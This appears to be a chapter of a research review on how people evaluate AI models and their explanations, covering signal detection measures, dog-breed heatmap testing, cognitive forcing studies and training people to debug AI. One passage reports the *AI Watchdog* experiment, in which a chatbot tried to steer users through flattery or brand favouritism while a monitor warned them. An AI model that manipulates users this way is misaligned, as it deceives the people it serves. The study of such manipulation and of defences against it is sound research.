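*From Evidence to Decision* found a trade-off between two kinds of error, which can look like better judgement when people have only become more suspicious. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) separates better judgement from greater suspicion. In its experiment, 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a text. The researchers randomly assigned them to no AI, a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with other interpretations to explore, or evidence without a recommendation. The designs differed more in the bias they produced than in performance.

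The researchers used two measures from signal detection theory. Sensitivity is how well a person tells the two kinds of case apart, and the criterion is how readily they say yes. If *H* is the share of real cases a person reports and *F* is the share of false alarms, and *Z* converts each share to standard deviations on a normal curve, then

sensitivity = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

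Suppose one tester rejects 84 per cent of faulty models and 50 per cent of sound ones, and another rejects 50 per cent of faulty models and 16 per cent of sound ones. Both have a sensitivity of about 1. The first has a criterion of −0.5 and the second has a criterion of 0.5, so the first catches more faulty models only by rejecting more models of both kinds.

Evaluative AI is still mostly a proposal. In the position paper *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) argue for building such systems on formal models of argument. Like Lai and Tan's participants, the people in these experiments were deciding about individual cases. Someone who wants to know whether a breed classifier is fit for use would have to ask for evidence about a different hypothesis, such as "this model relies on the scenery".

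### What a tester loses

When a fault shows in the predicted labels, hiding them removes the best evidence of it. In the invented example of the model with the reset last layer, three wrong labels out of four raised the chance of a fault from 20 to 91 per cent. If the tester sees only the heatmaps and three out of four look odd, the chance rises to 53 per cent. Some faults may not show in the heatmaps at all. When a working classifier is given a photo of a dog breed it was never trained on, the heatmap may still highlight the dog, and a tester who can't see the label would have no reason to suspect a problem.

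Hiding the label also makes the heatmaps harder to read. A heatmap explains the model's output for one class, and heat on a brown and white coat means something different if the class is "beagle" than if it is "Saint Bernard". Without the label, a tester can spot a reason that would be bad for every breed, such as the canyon, but can't tell whether the model has misidentified the dog.

### Labels first, then reasons

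A two-stage check would use the evidence that the labels provide and still make testers look at the explanations. In the first stage, the tester sees photographs with the model's labels and the correct breeds, and rejects the model if too many labels are wrong. In the second, the tester sees only photographs that the model labelled correctly, together with heatmaps, and says what the model relied on and whether it would work elsewhere. The labels can stay visible in the second stage because they are all correct, whether the model is sound or faulty. A reviewer of the 2020 dog-breed paper proposed something close to this second stage.

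Suppose the invented example has 1,000 models: 800 sound, 100 with a reset layer and 100 spurious. If the first stage uses 20 photographs and requires 12 correct labels, it will reject nearly all the reset models and almost none of the others. If the tester then looks at ten heatmaps for each remaining model and flags those with at least six that look wrong, this will flag about 63 of the 100 spurious models and 38 of the 800 sound ones. With only four heatmaps and a threshold of three, it would flag 48 spurious models and 67 sound ones, so most of the flagged models would be sound. These figures assume that the heatmaps are independent, and the second stage would do worse if they weren't. It therefore makes more sense to test a flagged model on photographs with new backgrounds than to reject it outright.

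Testers would need a warning that a correct label is not evidence that the highlighted features are the right ones, since some of the bird practitioners assumed it was. They should also keep the photographs that the model mislabelled in the first stage, which a second stage limited to correct labels would leave out. A husky on snow labelled as a wolf, for example, can reveal a spurious signal more clearly than a heatmap.

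None of these studies tested the whole procedure. The spurious conditions in the two dog-breed studies resembled the second stage because the labels looked right, but neither study included a separate first stage.

A direct test would randomly assign testers to the two-stage check or to the usual screen, which shows labels and heatmaps together for a mixture of right and wrong predictions. Both groups would judge the same sound, reset and spurious models for the same amount of time. The researchers would compare the groups' sensitivity to reset models and to spurious models separately, since the check could improve sensitivity to one but not the other.

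## Making people think before they judge

Cognitive forcing adds a step to the interface that makes people think before they accept a model's output. Unlike hiding the label, it leaves all the evidence available to the tester. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives the examples of checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and having to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

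Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI systems that explain their suggestions. They start from dual-process theory, which distinguishes quick judgement by rules of thumb from slow, deliberate analysis. They argue that because analysing every explanation takes effort, people instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is and use that impression to decide when to follow its suggestions. If this is right, a clearer heatmap would change little unless something also made people study it.

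### Answering first, waiting and asking

The researchers tested three forms of cognitive forcing. Applied to the photograph of the beagle, they would work like this:

- **Answering first.** The tester sees only the photograph and names the breed. The label and heatmap then appear, and the tester can change the answer. The researchers expected people to read the explanation when the AI disagreed with them, because they would want to know why.
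- **Waiting.** The tester sees the photograph and a message that the AI is processing it. The label and heatmap appear after 30 seconds. The researchers expected people to form their own guess during the wait and then check whether the explanation supported it.
- **Asking.** The label and heatmap stay hidden unless the tester clicks a button. The researchers expected people to pay more attention to an explanation they had requested. They also cite evidence that people resist unrequested advice that contradicts their own first idea.

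All three designs show the explanation together with the AI's answer. So they make people think more about the photograph, but not necessarily about the explanation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* describes cognitive forcing as giving people the explanation while withholding the decision, but that description fits the explanation-only screen in Gajos and Mamykina's study better than it fits these designs.

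### Replacing the bread

Buçinca and colleagues analysed data from 199 online workers in the United States. The workers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. They did not judge whether the AI was faulty.

A simulated AI made the right suggestion for 75 per cent of the meals. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and four possible replacements, with the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. Whenever it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A careful reader could catch the mistake by noticing, for example, that bread was on the plate but not on the list.

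In one condition, workers had no AI. In others, they saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one version added a note on the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. The remaining conditions each used one of the three forcing designs. Each worker tried two different conditions, with 12 scored meals in each.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
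| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best replacement when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Cognitive forcing clearly reduced overreliance on the AI when people chose which ingredient to replace. On the full decision, which included choosing the replacement, overreliance fell from 30 to 26 per cent, but the drop was not significant. Where the AI was wrong, people who used the forcing designs still did much worse than people who had no AI.

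The paper's tables don't separate out the meals where the AI was right, but the averages imply the results for them. People picked the right ingredient for roughly 72 per cent of those meals when they saw everything at once and 67 per cent with cognitive forcing, compared with 40 per cent without AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues likewise say that cognitive forcing in this study reduced reliance on correct predictions as well as wrong ones. If cognitive forcing truly raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 when the AI was right, it would improve people's overall accuracy only with an AI that is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. These figures are rough because the 5-point loss is within the margin of error.

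The study can't show whether people used the explanations more, because no group saw the AI's suggestions without explanations. Workers may have compared the list of ingredients with the plate, as the researchers hoped, or they may have spotted the bread themselves during the wait and kept their own answer. In the on-demand design, anyone who never clicked the button saw neither the AI's suggestion nor its explanation, and could have matched the AI's mistake only by coincidence.

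Many workers in the answer-first design probably gave up a correct answer. If they started out as accurate as the people with no AI, about half of them had the right ingredient before they saw the AI's wrong one, yet the three forcing designs averaged 27 per cent correct, with no significant difference between them. Only about 44 people used each design, too few to show which works best, and the estimate-first experiment on apartment prices doesn't settle it either.

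### Less popular with the people it helped

According to Buçinca and colleagues, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The average ratings only partly support this. On a five-point scale, people rated the cognitive forcing designs as more complex than the other designs (2.95 against 2.64), but trust (3.72 against 3.91) and wanting to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) did not differ significantly. People found the task equally difficult with both, which is surprising if cognitive forcing made them think harder.

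The main evidence for the trade-off is correlational. People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust the system less and like it less. But someone who catches an AI making mistakes has good reason to trust it less, so the low ratings may come from seeing the mistakes rather than from the design. Lower trust is also the right outcome when a tester is checking a faulty model.

The researchers also used four questions to measure people's need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split the group at the median score.

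| When the AI was wrong | High need for cognition: at once, then forcing | Low need for cognition: at once, then forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient | 8%, 29% | 9%, 26% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | 77%, 57% | 50%, 37% |
| Also chose the best replacement | 2%, 11% | 3%, 6% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that cognitive forcing mostly benefited people who enjoy thinking, and they warn that it could widen the gap between them and people who enjoy it less. Both halves of the participants got better at picking the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 percentage points. The reductions in overreliance and the improvement in the full decision were significant only in the half that enjoyed thinking more. But this doesn't establish that the effects differed between the halves, and the gaps are small relative to the standard errors. The half that enjoyed thinking more also trusted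 the forcing designs less than the simple ones (3.56 against 3.89), while trust in the other half was 3.93 for both.

### Warnings, partial explanations and a second opinion

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a more recent experiment with a language model, found that less forcing worked better. In it, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at set points, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. They made a decision after each attempt. There were five groups of 30. One had no protection, and another saw a warning when a separate program detected manipulation. A third saw the same warning but also had to write a reply. The other two had a briefing beforehand, and one of them also did a writing exercise.

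People with no protection went along with the chatbot in 71.7 per cent of decisions, compared with 53.7 per cent for people who saw the plain warning. Those who also had to write a reply did not differ detectably from the unprotected group. The researchers suggest that writing may have taken attention away from the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention or mental load. With 30 people per group, they could have missed a modest benefit from the written reply, so the result is better evidence for the warning than against the reply.

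The warning made people comply less but didn't make them more likely to flag messages as manipulative. They may have become warier whenever a warning appeared. The paper describes such a monitor as a second layer of persuasion. Every scored decision followed an attempt at manipulation, so the experiment can't show whether a warning would also have made people less likely to follow good advice. The same doubt applies to the outlier message in the apartment study.

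Other researchers have tried changing the explanation by leaving part of it out, so that people have to work out the rest. *AI Watchdog* cites earlier work in which partial explanations reduced overreliance less than full ones did. For someone checking a model, the missing part could be the evidence of the fault. A heatmap that showed only the warmest half of the dog would make the tester think, but perhaps about the wrong thing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* applies the approach to AI-assisted writing, where people check a plan for carrying out a task. It cautions that too much disruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse.

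*Dissenting Explanations* proposes showing people an argument against the model's prediction. Two models can perform equally well overall and still disagree about an input, so the interface can show a second model's opposite answer and explain it. In a study of deceptive reviews, this reduced overreliance without reducing overall accuracy. Because each review had only two possible answers, people who rejected more wrong predictions got more of those reviews right. If overall accuracy stayed the same, they must also have rejected more correct predictions.

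Seeing a second model's output could help a tester notice what is odd about the canyon heatmap, much as the side-by-side layout probably helped workers compare two classifiers of religious messages. But it would only help if the second model had learned something different. Two models trained on the same photographs would probably both rely on the canyon and give the same label.

### Debugging an AI before relying on it

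Training takes place before the decisions. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested a form of training similar to a tester's work. Its hypothesis was that people who had looked for errors in an AI's answers and explanations would become better at judging when to rely on it.

The study recruited 324 online workers and excluded 90 who failed attention checks, leaving 234. The task was again to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. Participants read each review and gave an answer, then saw the AI's answer and the review's ten most influential words, highlighted by LIME, before giving a final answer. They judged ten reviews this way before the training and ten afterwards. The AI was right about eight in each set, but participants did not learn this.

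Between the two sets, three groups debugged the AI on eight more reviews. They saw its answer and the highlighted words, coloured by how strongly each pointed to "deceptive" or "genuine". They corrected any highlights they thought were wrong and said whether the AI's answer was right. They then got feedback on whether it was right and which highlights they should have changed. The AI was right about four reviews and wrong about four, and its explanations were informative for two of each. One group saw the reviews in random order, another started with the AI's good work, and the third started with its failures. A control group of 57 judged the same eight reviews normally, without feedback.

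Besides accuracy, He and colleagues measured how often people switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it. They also separated useful switching from harmful switching with two ratios:

reliance on the AI = (wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer) ÷ (all wrong first answers where the AI was right)

self-reliance = (right first answers kept when the AI was wrong) ÷ (all right first answers where the AI was wrong)

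A person who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first ratio and 0 on the second, and a person who never follows it scores 0 and 1. Better judgement should raise at least one ratio without lowering the other. Finally, participants estimated how many of the ten reviews the AI had judged correctly.

| | All debugging groups: before, after | Group that saw the failures first: before, after |
|---|---|---|
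| Accuracy | 67%, 63% | 68%, 63% |
| Switched after disagreeing | 34%, 28% | 39%, 29% |
| Reliance on the AI when it was right | 0.38, 0.30 | 0.43, 0.29 |
| Self-reliance when the AI was wrong | 0.64, 0.61 | 0.59, 0.61 |
| Estimate of the AI's score (actual score 8) | 6.0, 5.9 | 6.0, 5.6 |

The training did not have the intended effect. People switched to the AI's answer less often, and most of the drop was in cases where the AI was right and they were wrong. They got no better at rejecting its wrong answers, although the figures for this are unreliable because the AI made only two mistakes in each set.

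The debugging may not have caused the decline. Accuracy fell significantly within the debugging groups, but the change in reliance did not differ significantly across all four groups, including the control group. People may have got tired. The study took them 51 minutes on average, and the researchers had planned and paid for 30.

### Why the training failed

He and colleagues suggest that people who saw the AI's weaknesses early formed a bad impression and did not adjust it enough. This fits the larger drop in the group that started with the failures, but the order of the reviews had no significant effect. They also point out that 14 people in the group that started with the good work matched or beat the AI on the second set, compared with 9 in each of the other debugging groups. In the control group, 11 people did, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

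They also suggest that people overestimated themselves. Participants thought they had got about 6.5 of their ten final answers right, and the AI fewer than six. Those who had done worst on the first set gave the AI the lowest estimates, 4.7 on average. This could explain why people relied too little on the AI in general, but they already underestimated it before the training, and the average estimate hardly changed afterwards.

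The sample of reviews is another possible reason. The researchers deliberately had the AI get only half of the eight debugging reviews right, to encourage a critical attitude and avoid revealing its real accuracy. But the feedback on those reviews was participants' only information about how often the AI was right. An AI with a true accuracy of 80 per cent would get four or fewer of eight reviews right only about 6 per cent of the time, so anyone who took the feedback seriously had good reason to rely on the AI less.

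The feedback on the highlights may have been misleading too. The researchers had used guidelines for recognising deceptive reviews to decide which highlights were correct. In one example, they told participants that the AI had marked "Monaco" as deceptive when it should be neutral. But if the AI did treat "Monaco" as a sign of deception, LIME's highlight was accurate and the fault was in the AI. He and colleagues think the exercise may have made the highlights seem less plausible. People who learn to dismiss odd explanations as wrong will miss the faults in a model that such explanations can reveal.

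People in this training study worked directly with explanations, but its outcome measures were about the AI's answers. The results show that people accepted those answers less often. They don't show whether the training made people use the highlights more or less, because the second set of reviews was never shown without highlights.

The briefings in *AI Watchdog* were also a kind of training. The briefed groups flagged manipulative messages most often, though the differences were not significant. They still complied about as often as people with no protection. Learning to recognise a problem may not be enough to change what people do about it. Similarly, Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which interventions at the moment of diagnosis improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand.

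There is even less evidence about rewards and accountability. Higher pay reduced overreliance in the maze study, but not necessarily by making people use the explanations. No study seems to have tested whether people use explanations more when they have to justify their verdicts to someone else. A company could easily require this, but testers might then choose whichever verdict is easiest to defend, and a verdict based on a wrong label is easier to defend than one based on an odd heatmap.

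### From single answers to a whole model

Almost all of this evidence concerns single decisions. *To Err Is AI!* comes closest to testing how people judge a whole model. Its participants estimated how many answers the AI had got right, and their estimates did not improve. But an accuracy estimate is a judgement about labels, so someone could estimate the canyon model's accuracy perfectly without noticing that the model relied on the canyon.

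So far, studies have tested only reminders as a way to make people think before they judge whether a model is fit for use. In the 2022 dog-breed study, a warning about spurious signals made people judge the normal model more harshly and had no clear benefit. A nudge from the researchers made the practitioners in the bird study think further, but that study had no comparison group.

How much cognitive forcing would help a tester depends partly on whether anything surprises them. The answer-first design relies on disagreement to make people curious, but a model that has learned the backgrounds will usually name the same breed as the tester. The tester may even become more confident in the model. When participants in a study by He and colleagues found that the AI agreed with their first answer, their confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale.

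To catch this type of fault, testers would have to commit to a reason instead of a label. They could mark the parts of the photograph that a sound model should use before seeing the heatmap. A tester who had marked the ears and muzzle would then see the heatmap highlight the canyon wall. The answer-first design relies on this kind of disagreement.

The heatmaps would also have to contain usable evidence, which is doubtful for the SmoothGrad heatmaps in the 2022 dog-breed study. If two models' heatmaps look the same, a tester can't use them to tell the models apart, however hard they think, and people who try hard may find patterns that aren't there. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* criticises cognitive forcing for explaining only the machine's decision, not the alternatives. That is a serious limitation for someone choosing a diagnosis, but it matters less to a tester,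 who wants to know about the machine's decision.

Cognitive forcing may also help less when people are already judging a model. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that asking people to predict an AI's output is a strong form of cognitive forcing. Asking them whether a model is ready to be sold might have some of the same effect. If so, the dog-breed testers were already thinking harder about the explanations than the people choosing ingredients, and an extra step would help them less.

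More suspicious testers would also reject more sound models. Suppose cognitive forcing changed verdicts on models as much as it changed choices about meals, and a company tested 1,000 models, of which 100 were faulty. Testers would catch 19 more faulty models but also reject 45 more sound ones. The company might accept this if selling a faulty model cost far more than rechecking a sound one.

The delay matters less for testers than for people making routine decisions. A 30-second wait is a nuisance to a doctor who faces it with every patient, but a tester might face it for ten photographs and then approve a model that will label millions. Buçinca and colleagues propose saving the most effective designs for the few decisions where they are likely to help most, and approving a model for sale could be one of those decisions.
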